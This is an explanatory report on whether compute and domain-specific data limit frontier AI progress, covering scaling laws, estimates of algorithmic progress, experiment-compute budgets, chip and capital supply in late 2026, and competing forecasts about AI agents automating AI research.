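# Compute and domain data as limits on frontier AI progress, and what autonomous experimentation would change

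## What sets the pace of frontier AI progress

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each generation so far has written longer programs, solved harder mathematics and worked for longer without help than the one before. The pace of progress depends on computing power (compute), data, and research by people or machines, and these inputs grow at different speeds.

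Some forecasters think compute and specialised data are the scarce inputs and will keep limiting progress even as AI systems take over more of the research. AI systems already do a good deal of that research. *Technical primer*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, describes AI agents, which are systems that work through a task over many steps. These agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. If such agents become cheap and good at research, it is an open question whether they would give AI progress a limited boost or cause runaway acceleration.

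### From a research idea to a released model

A researcher might suspect that some change, such as a different mix of training data, would let a model learn more from the same amount of computation. To find out, she has to run an experiment, so she trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and compares them. If the change helps, she tries it on larger models, because a change that works at small scale can fail at large scale. This testing uses large amounts of *experiment compute*, the computation that goes into trying out research ideas before and between the runs that produce a model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

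The company then carries out the training runs that produce the model itself, and the computation used in these runs is called *training compute*. The model first learns to predict text from a huge general collection. Later the company adds *domain data*, which is data specific to a field of work, such as expert solutions, graded tasks, records of real work and measurements. Part of this later training takes place in *reinforcement-learning environments*, which are simulated tasks with a grader attached. The model attempts a task, the grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model toward whatever scored well.

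Running the finished model, whether for customers or for the company's own staff, takes *inference compute*. An *experimenting agent* is an AI system that proposes, codes, runs and judges experiments with little human help. Because it is also a trained model, it needs inference compute to operate, plus more compute for the experiments themselves.

Every step requires *research labour*, meaning the thinking and engineering that people or AI systems do in AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides this labour roughly in two. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve compute. Research engineers write code, monitor experiments, fix bugs, build simulated environments and collect datasets.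 When the workshop took place in July 2025, AI systems were most useful for the engineering.

If the researcher's idea works, the next model needs less training compute to reach the same capability. This is a gain in *algorithmic efficiency*. Such gains have been large. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. *Software progress* is a broader term that covers every capability gain that does not come from more training compute, including gains from better algorithms, data, training methods and tools around the model.

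### Binding constraints

Suppose a company's researchers can design and code 200 experiments a month, but its chips can run only 50. If one experiment in ten produces a real improvement, the company finds five improvements a month. If it doubled its research staff, the researchers could design 400 experiments, but the chips would still run only 50 and the company would still find five improvements. If it doubled its chips instead, it would run 100 experiments and find ten improvements.

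Experiment compute is this company's *binding constraint*, meaning the input whose shortage sets the pace, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. With four times the chips, the company could run all 200 designs. Staff would then become the binding constraint, and any further chips would sit idle until the company hired more people.

The example is also too strict, because a company with 400 designs and room to test only 50 would not pick at random. If better selection raises the success rate from one in ten to one in five, the company gets its ten improvements without buying more chips. Research labour then substitutes for compute, and how far it can do so is one of the main disagreements between the two sides.

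### The claim, in three parts

The view that compute and domain data limit progress is really three propositions:

1. Compute limits progress. Without more chips to test ideas and train models, more ideas add little.
2. Domain data limits progress. Models become good at a field's work only with data from that field, and such data is slow and costly to get.
3. Cheap autonomous experiments would give a bounded boost. Experimenting agents would raise the pace by some factor, and compute and data would then hold it there.

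The case for compute as a limit is that every stage of AI research needs chips. An agent with a thousand ideas a day needs inference compute to generate them, experiment compute to find the good ones, and training compute to turn those into a better model. Cunningham and colleagues observe that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute, and that power, capital or the wider economy may slow that growth. Even people who expect an explosive speed-up treat compute as the thing to control. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies shift chips from capability research to customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. This is a forecast rather than a measurement, but it would make no sense if ideas alone drove progress.

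Training a model to do a particular real-world job well may take large volumes of data about that job, which Toner and colleagues call "last-mile" data. AI companies are well placed to gather data on AI research because they do it themselves, but they have no such advantage in running a factory or developing a drug. In many fields, even the best experts cannot reason their way to an answer and have to learn by trial and error. A company could therefore fully automate its own research and still have to wait for data in other fields.

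The bounded boost follows from Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science that speeding up one part of a process cannot cut the total time below what the other parts take. If coding and running experiments accounts for half the time between one model and the next, agents can at most double the pace of new models, by cutting that half to nothing. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in his own name, draws a similar conclusion from history. Smiths used iron to make more and better iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. The author calls this "weak recursion" and uses "strong recursion" for a technology that plans and builds its own successor. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion in AI and almost none of strong recursion, and he describes the weak form as "bounded by the capital its builders can marshal".

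A bounded speedup can still be large. If agents could take over work that fills nine tenths of the time instead of half, the same arithmetic gives a ceiling of ten times the old pace. According to the essay itself, weak recursion could bring a faster rise in capabilities than any so far, within a year or so. Anyone who says that agents would not drastically change the pace is claiming both that there is a ceiling and that it is low, and the second claim needs its own evidence.

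The three propositions also need not all be true or all be false. A lack of data might hold models back in medicine or law while AI research, which has plentiful data, speeds up a great deal. Even if compute limits progress at every moment, the boost could still be very large if agents keep finding ways to get more out of each chip.

### The rival view

People who expect a drastic speed-up start from the same inputs. Some of each generation's improvement is software progress, which comes from research labour, and AI agents can supply that labour in copies. Once agents can do most of the work, a company can expand its research by running more or better agents instead of hiring people. Better agents find better algorithms, which further improve the next agents on the same chips.

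Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI systems at first add perhaps 20% to research productivity. In this scenario, the multiplier grows to ten, a hundred, then a thousand as the systems take on longer and harder tasks, and bottlenecks that looked permanent are overcome because research on them has also sped up. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that a feedback loop in software could produce extremely fast progress. They also address the objection that this would require fast-growing compute.

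On this view, scarcity is one more research problem, which agents can work on by choosing better experiments, running smaller ones, and building some of the missing data themselves. An employee of a frontier company told the CSET workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement-learning environments, far more than he could have made alone. This is only an anecdote, and environments for easily simulated tasks may not help at all with tasks that are hard to simulate.

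Paul Christiano co-invented a standard method of training models on human feedback and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says he expects much faster capability gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. The comparison is a fair guide to how quickly a field can change but a weaker guide to bottlenecks, because AI researchers, unlike mathematicians checking a proof, can seldom check an idea without a training run.

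### A higher pace and a rising pace

Two measures can help show whether AI progress has sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Both rely mostly on clean tasks, which are much easier to set and grade. They therefore provide little information about what Toner and colleagues call "messy" tasks, where the instructions are vague, the context is large, other people are involved or success is hard to judge. Neither measure shows which input caused a gain.

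Suppose a capability score has been rising by 10 points a year when good experimenting agents arrive. If the pace doubles once and stays there, the score rises by 20 points in each of the next three years, for a total of 60. If the pace instead doubles every year, the score rises by 20, 40 and then 80 points, for a total of 140, and the gap keeps widening. The two paths are identical in the first year. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic's models have lately improved about twice as fast on certain tasks, which is consistent with either path.

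Cunningham and colleagues call the second path *self-sustaining acceleration* if it continues while outside inputs, such as people and training compute, stay fixed. This condition excludes acceleration funded by revenue. Better models bring in revenue, which buys chips and data for making still better models, so a company can go faster every year without its research accelerating itself.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a middle case, a "growth spurt", which they consider very likely because AI will help with some parts of model training more than with others. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that require 50 units of resources each, and agents can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that process reduces the total from 100 units to 55, but a second tenfold improvement reduces it only to 50.5. Other gains have a ceiling. If the low-level code that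 runs on the chips is at 50% of its possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. Progress does speed up during a spurt, and for a while it may look just like the start of a runaway.

The share of research that AI does is a separate matter from the pace of progress. Toner and colleagues describe a "fizzle", in which AI automates more and more of the research but each round yields too little to drive the next, so capabilities level off early. They also describe an "expanding pie", in which people keep finding new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. In that scenario, progress might be very rapid with humans still central to it.

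### Why experts still disagree

The CSET workshop brought together researchers, forecasters and policy experts from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half. Participants with strong views fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other expecting slower progress and an earlier plateau. Both groups agreed that an explosive scenario was possible and worth preparing for.

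They doubted that new evidence would settle the matter in advance, because each side can fit the other's facts into its own view. Models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor tooling that would soon improve. When AI takes over another batch of research tasks, those who expect fast progress see evidence of momentum. Sceptics reply that these tasks were the ones that are easy to specify and grade, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the next bottleneck sooner.

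Sixteen months later, AISI had much more evidence but still did not commit to one forecast. Its primer describes the extent and speed of automation as uncertain and says progress could slow down or speed up. In a letter to the British prime minister, the institute wrote that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. According to a summary in the business magazine Inc. Russia, the letter also lists too little compute, too little new training data, and the inability of AI systems to interpret ambiguous results on their own as possible limits on progress.

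## How training compute drives progress

A language model learns by guessing the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its *loss* measures how wrong the guesses are. The less probability the model gave to the token that came next, the higher the loss. Loss falls along a smooth curve as models and datasets grow, and researchers call a formula for that curve a *scaling law*.

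The best-known scaling law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who published it in 2022 after training more than 400 models. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a chart in that paper and found that the published constants fitted them badly, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected version is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

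L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The first term is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from the limited amount of training text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

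The Chinchilla model, after which the law is named, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. For a model of that size and training, the formula predicts a loss of 1.974, which is 0.157 above the floor. With ten times the compute, making both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times larger is near-optimal and lowers the predicted loss to 1.921, or 0.104 above the floor. This removes a third of the avoidable error, meaning the loss above the floor. Another tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left, and halving the avoidable error takes roughly fifty times the compute.

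Compute has grown fast enough to make such steps possible. The most compute-intensive models have used about five times more training compute each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a tenfold rise takes about 17 months. If the trend lasted until 2030, training runs would use about 3,000 times more compute than at the time of the report.

The formula is only a fit to past runs, and it is least reliable far outside their range. *Skaling* (2026) compared it with a newer formula on one large set of training runs. The newer formula cut the prediction error from 0.77 to 0.41 within the range of the data, but only from 2.46 to 2.32 in the furthest extrapolation.

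### From loss to capability

When loss falls from 1.974 to 1.921, the probability the model typically gives to the right token rises only from 13.9% to 14.6%. But loss is an average over all tokens, so a digit that decides whether a calculation is right counts no more than a comma. The formula therefore doesn't show which skills a larger model will gain, or when.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, examined the link between compute and capability more directly. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family share nearly the same training methods. They used METR's task-length measure, although they inferred most of the values from other benchmarks. Over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, each tenfold increase was associated with tasks about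 2.8 times longer.

At that rate, fivefold yearly growth in training compute would alone roughly double the task length every year. METR found that it doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so training compute can't have been the only cause.

The loss formula doesn't capture some of the other gains. A review by Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved on science and mathematics tests about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute.

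### Dividing past gains between compute and software

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how much of past progress came from better algorithms and how much from more compute. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and their results on standard text collections. They modified Hoffmann's scaling law so that each parameter and token counted for more every year, as if better algorithms had made the model and dataset bigger. By fitting this to the data, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

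Between 2014 and 2023, efficiency gains at that rate were equivalent to having 22,000 times more compute. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. Together, these produced a 22-billion-fold increase in *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, training compute accounted for a little under two thirds of the increase. Ho and colleagues also estimated each factor's average contribution within their fitted model, and attributed 60 to 95% of progress to compute.

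Forecasters still use this kind of multiplication. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies an algorithmic gain of 3× a year by two other yearly factors, 1.5 and 2.5, and rounds the result down to tenfold growth in effective compute.

The main weakness of Ho and colleagues' estimate is that algorithms improved at the same time as training runs grew. Hardly anyone trained 2014 algorithms with 2023 amounts of compute, so no comparison in the data directly shows a 22,000-fold gain. The result therefore depends on the assumption that an improvement cuts the compute needed by the same factor in a small training run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which algorithms changed the scaling exponents over time. These fitted the data nearly as well, so the historical record alone isn't enough to tell which version is right.

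Later estimates tend to be higher, but they are no more certain. Epoch AI's review sorts them into two kinds. In the simpler kind, a researcher picks a level of capability and tracks how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. There are few models to compare, so one unusual pair can badly distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Treated as a trend, that would be a fivefold gain every month, or 244-million-fold in a year.

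The other kind fits a statistical model to many systems at once, as Ho and colleagues did. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this with AI models scored on many benchmarks. Its main method gives a gain of 6× a year, and two alternative methods give 10× and 20×. Across all the studies in Epoch AI's review, the error bars run from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

The reviewer's own best guess is 10× a year, and he judges that there is an 80% chance the true figure is between 2× and 50×. Companies publish little about the compute they use in later training, so no estimate properly covers that stage. Critics have also found large possible biases in the estimates. The reviewer concedes that one of his, which he made by assuming that all companies have equally good software at any moment, may put the growth rate up to nine times too high.

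Still, software has probably improved quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates and finds that the fall in training costs is consistent with the fall in the cost of running models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. It is less clear what improved. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10× a year it should be about a million times more efficient, but the two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain that. Epoch AI's review offers two explanations. One is better data, which all these estimates count as software. The other is that a few algorithms became more valuable as training runs grew.

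### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Suppose a new algorithm matches an old one with half the compute in a small training run, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold rise in compute. In a run 1,000 times larger, it needs only a sixteenth of the old algorithm's compute, although nobody has improved it. Anyone who compares each year's best model with the old algorithm will measure rapid algorithmic progress, but only for as long as training runs keep growing.

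Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether this had happened. They took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. The separate gains, including the one from switching from an earlier design, multiply to 21.7×, but the measured combined gain was 7.9×. Even when they included generous estimates from other studies for better data and other changes they had not tested, they could explain only a 76-fold gain at small scale, far below 22,000-fold.

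Gundlach and colleagues then compared Transformers with LSTMs at several sizes. The LSTM, which reads text one token at a time, was the standard design before the Transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this widening gap to 2023 levels of compute, they estimate that switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer made training 352 times as compute-efficient. Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of about 7 times, using a model in which the Transformer's advantage is nearly the same at every scale.

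The second improvement whose benefit grew with scale was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most extra compute into larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that models and datasets should grow in equal proportion. The two rules work about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's group tested, but the older one wastes more and more compute as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the newer rule made training 3.7× more compute-efficient at 2023 levels of compute.

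Multiplying this by the 2.6× from all the improvements that don't depend on scale gives a total gain of 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, the new design and the new spending rule account for 88% of that gain.

The largest Transformer in these comparisons had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out in its review that the result extrapolates trends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two scaling exponents by 25% in either direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. But they acknowledge that Transformers have had years of tuning and that LSTMs might compare better if tuned as thoroughly. They ran no experiments on data quality, and their study covers progress only up to 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

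If they are even roughly right, past progress can't be neatly divided into a compute share and a software share. They estimate that algorithms may have improved efficiency only about twentyfold over the period for a small run of 10^16 operations, compared with 3,360-fold at 2023 levels of compute. On a logarithmic scale, more than 60% of the software gain was therefore available only to companies that had also scaled up. That part required both the new algorithms and the compute, so crediting it to both makes the shares add up to more than 100%. Crediting it to compute alone raises compute's share from a little under two thirds to more than four fifths, using Ho and colleagues' figure of million-fold growth in training compute.

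The measured speed of software progress also depends on the baseline model. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the model for each token. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger models of this type would show efficiency gains of about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but compared with an ordinary Transformer they would show a constant twofold advantage and no yearly progress.

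If software gains depend on growing training runs, the case that compute limits progress is stronger, because a slowdown in compute would reduce the gains from both larger runs and better software. Small experiments could also miss the most valuable ideas, because an algorithm that helps in large runs may look ordinary, or even harmful, in small ones.

But software also seems able to improve without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold. Neither the switch from LSTMs nor the growth of training runs can explain that fall, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer and the target stayed the same, though better data and faster chips may explain part of it. Epoch AI's review also reports that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which the reviewer thinks better data explains more easily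 than scale does. Dependence on scale may therefore account for much of the progress up to 2023 and less of the progress since.

### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill and colleagues used their measurements to forecast how a slowdown in compute would affect the length of tasks AI can complete. Their model rests on four assumptions:

- Task length depends on effective compute.
- Algorithms improve only through experiment compute, and each further improvement may be harder to find than the last.
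- Task length and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025.
- Training compute and experiment compute grow in proportion, so one growth rate describes both.

Put together, these give a simple formula:

growth in task length = 0.454 × (1 + r) × growth in compute

The 0.454 is the slope from the Llama and Qwen comparison, and it means that a tenfold rise in compute corresponds to tasks 2.8 times as long. The term r is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises for each 1% increase in experiment compute. Because both numbers are constant, task length and compute grow at proportional rates. If compute growth halves, growth in task length also halves, because the slowdown affects both training runs and the search for better algorithms.

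The forecast is based on OpenAI's projection of its computing budget, as reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. A model that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies. Longer tasks and higher reliability are delayed more because more of the progress they require falls after the slowdown begins.

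They checked two of their modelling choices. First, they assumed that algorithmic progress depends on human researchers as well as experiment compute, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year as it had at OpenAI. Halving compute growth then cut growth in task length by about 45% instead of 50%. Second, they allowed for diminishing returns, because the Llama and Qwen data levelled off slightly at the top. This made the delays longer, with week-long tasks at 50% reliability slipping by seven years instead of two.

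Whitfill and colleagues say that their model rules out runaway software progress, because it assumes that experiment compute is what limits progress in algorithms. The check with human staff relaxes this assumption a little, but 1.6-fold growth in labour is far below what a company could achieve by running more copies of an AI agent. The forecast therefore can't count as evidence for the compute-limited view, since it only shows what a compute slowdown would do if that view is correct.

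The assumption of steady growth also no longer fits the data. In updated measurements, METR (2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months before. Total compute doesn't seem to have sped up to match. One possible reason is that companies had used little compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase it very quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share of the training budget, its compute can grow only as fast as the budget does, and the older relationship between compute and progress might return. If better algorithms or AI's own research work caused the change, there is no such reason to expect the older relationship to return.

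### Supply in late 2026

Compute was still growing fast in late 2026. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October, 110% more than a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that demand still exceeds supply. Nvidia expects total revenue to grow by about 75% in its next financial year, slower than the 103% of the latest quarter. It raised that forecast from 70% partly because it expects to secure more manufacturing capacity.

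Memory looks like the tightest part of the supply chain. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of long-term deals for memory. It also signed new partners for chip packaging and for substrates, the layers that connect a chip to its circuit board. Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs on existing orders and plans to revise its prices next year. If prices rise, each dollar customers spend will buy less compute than it otherwise would.

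The evidence on power is more indirect. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 investment by $5 billion because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries". A power shortage could cause such a delay, but so could slow construction or late equipment. The cut is also small compared with the remaining $170 billion budget. Nvidia has pledged $105 billion in credit support for a single data-centre campus in Ohio, which OpenAI will use under 20-year leases. A project of that size must secure its site, power and financing years before it can be used to train a model.

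Money is plentiful, but it has become harder to raise. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, and plan to spend $720 to $740 billion over the full year. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that this spending turned the cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon negative. Google's parent company Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Alphabet then lost nearly $500 billion of market value in a record share-price fall, although slowing growth in its search business also worried investors.

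Spending will probably rise again in 2027, though more slowly. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre builders could spend up to $1,163 billion, about $163 billion more than they bring in. If the estimate covers the same four companies, even its upper end means growth of about 60%, compared with 84% in the latest quarter. These companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

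Spending growth of 60 to 80% a year can't by itself sustain fivefold annual growth in training compute. The rest has to come from chips that do more per dollar, longer training runs, or a larger share of a company's compute going into training. A company that uses only a tenth of its research compute for final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, could make one run up to ten times larger without buying more chips. That would cover about 17 months of growth at the fivefold rate, but it would leave no research compute for experiments.

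Shortages of memory and finished data centres are most likely to slow compute growth first, probably through 2027, since customers already want more chips than Nvidia can deliver. Money is more likely to be the limit from about 2028, once the largest companies can no longer pay for much of the expansion out of their own profits. Money could become the limit sooner if their investors refuse to fund another year of negative cash flow.

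## Why testing research ideas takes so much compute

A shortage of chips slows progress long before the final training run, because nobody can reliably predict which changes will improve a model. For example, adding scientific papers to the training text can make a small model worse, even though they look like ideal material. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) uses this case to explain why teams have to run experiments rather than rely on reasoning alone. It describes how a team at Hugging Face, which hosts and builds open AI models, trained SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters.

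### From a small run to the full model

Researchers start from a *baseline*, a model design and training method that already works. They test one change at a time against it in a small model. Each test has to be quick, so they can run many, and precise enough to distinguish a real gain from random variation. If the change helps, it becomes part of the baseline, and the next idea has to beat the improved version. Hugging Face warns against trying every combination, since no team has the time or the compute.

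At this stage, choosing an idea and interpreting a disappointing result can be harder than the computing itself. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, quotes a researcher who imagined handing this work to an AI agent. If the agent reported that a new design had failed, the researcher would not know whether the design was bad or the agent had made a coding mistake.

The team then repeats the test in larger runs. Suppose idea A cuts the compute needed to match the baseline by 20% in a tiny run, by 10% in a run ten times larger, and by nothing in a run a hundred times larger. Idea B saves nothing in the tiny run, 5% in the next and 10% in the largest. A team that ran only the tiny test would pick A, although B looks better for a big model. With three sizes, the team can see the trend and extend it to larger models. The forecast becomes less reliable the further it extends, so the team also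 tests the most promising changes at a sizeable fraction of full scale.

Next, the researchers check that the gain persists when combined with their other planned changes. Improvements often overlap, as they did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, so the combined gain can be much smaller than the separate gains suggest. The researchers also need test material the model hasn't seen, because otherwise a change that helps it memorise will look like a gain in intelligence. In a talk about training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's staff said their best test material was the company's own internal code, which they knew was not public (*GPT-4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from the talk).

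OpenAI began planning and reducing risks for GPT-4.5 a year before training, and did several very large trial runs as preparation, according to Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of the same talk. Once the full run started, staff spent much of their time watching the loss curve, and about half of the signs that looked really bad turned out to be harmless. OpenAI's Mark Chen told Big Technology that the company often stops large runs partway, analyses what is happening and restarts them. So even the final run is partly an experiment, and people have to judge when to intervene.

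### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a company has $4 billion a year for experiments, and a frontier training run costs $400 million. The second figure is close to what OpenAI probably spent on GPT-4.5. The middle of the ranges that Epoch AI gives is about 63,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for four months, at a little over $2 per chip for each hour. The experiment budget then equals ten frontier runs. If the company spent all of it on tests of a single size, it could afford the following:

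| Size of each test, as a share of a frontier run | Cost of each test | Tests per year | Time each test takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $400,000 | 10,000 | 8 days on 1,000 chips |
| 1% | $4 million | 1,000 | 15 days on 5,000 chips |
| 10% | $40 million | 100 | 39 days on 20,000 chips |

In practice the company would mix test sizes. It could test 4,000 ideas at 0.1%, retest the best 300 at 1%, and then retest the best 30 of those at 10%. The small tests would cost $1.6 billion, and the medium and large ones $1.2 billion each, so the 330 medium and large tests would use 60% of the money. An idea that goes through all three stages spends about two months in training runs. The company could shorten that time with more chips but not with faster thinking.

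If AI agents supplied ten times as many ideas, testing all 40,000 at 0.1% would cost $16 billion, four times the budget. The agents would therefore also have to be good at choosing which ideas to test, or make each test cheaper.

The example assumes that a useful test has to be a certain fraction of a frontier run. If that is right, growth in compute doesn't allow more tests, because the compute each test needs grows as fast as the total. But if a test of a fixed size stays informative as frontier runs grow, five times as much compute allows five times as many tests. The view that compute limits progress is much stronger in the first case.

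### Small beginnings

Many important techniques came out of small experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 techniques used in two leading families of open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their predecessors. All 36 are for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Barnett estimated how much computation the experiments in each technique's original paper used. About half of the techniques could still have been developed if experiments had been limited to the computation used to train GPT-2. A limit of eight H100 chips would also have allowed about half. The experiments in the 2017 Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/15,000 of the computation used to train Chinchilla.

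A quarter of the techniques took almost no computation. Some of these do the same mathematics more efficiently without changing the model's output, so nobody has to train a whole model to check its quality. They may still need many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, took a negligible number of operations but needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

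These figures understate how much compute the discoveries took. Published papers leave out many failed experiments, and if a laboratory tests twenty ideas for each one that works, with similar compute for each test, a success takes twenty times as much compute as the successful test alone. Barnett also didn't count later papers that confirmed a technique at larger scale, or anything that closed companies kept to themselves. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to save compute, and some could probably have made the same discoveries with less.

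The compute used to first test a new technique has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding techniques that needed almost none, while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year. First tests therefore use more compute than before but a smaller share of what a frontier run uses, which suggests that this share doesn't have to stay fixed. Later tests may be different, because they are meant to show whether a gain holds at scale.

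Small experiments can make an idea look better or worse than it would at a larger scale. Hugging Face's team found that some changes that looked promising in small runs didn't carry over to larger ones. Conversely, a researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) said that training on human feedback works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. Anyone who had tried it only on the older models might have dropped it.

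A small test can also show that an idea is good without showing how good it is. The Transformer's inventors could show with little compute that it beat earlier designs, but not how much its advantage might grow with scale.

How well a result carries over to larger models also depends on what the team measures. A change that lowers loss is relatively easy to follow from one model size to the next because loss is predictable. OpenAI's staff described this predictability as one of the two defining features of the GPT models. A change meant to help with long, difficult tasks is harder to test on small models, because a model that can't do the task at all will fail with or without the change. Small tests are therefore probably a better substitute for large ones in pre-training than in the later stages that teach a model to reason and act.

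### How companies divide their compute

OpenAI's accounts for 2024 are the best-known evidence of how much a frontier company spends on experiments. According to press reports on documents for investors, the company spent $3 billion on training compute and recorded another $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period, which puts research compute at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. It then estimated that the final training runs for models OpenAI released or announced from about spring 2024 to spring 2025 cost roughly $500 million, or 10% of that total.

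The inputs are uncertain, partly because the documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last months of the year are projections. But it is fairly safe to conclude that final runs took a minority of the money. Even with the highest values in Epoch AI's ranges for chip count, run length and price, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion, under a quarter of the total.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since published comparable figures in documents they filed before going public. Denain and Wu (2026) used these documents in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* and found that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's research and development compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a family of video models whose training cost is very uncertain. Without those models, it falls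 to about 12%. That figure is too low because Denain and Wu could remove the models' final training runs but not the research behind them.

A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, since it can copy what works. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Hugging Face also fits it with SmolLM3, which it built on a well-tested design. *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of the playbook, reports that SmolLM3's experiments and debugging took over 160,000 chip-hours, a little more than half as many as the final run.

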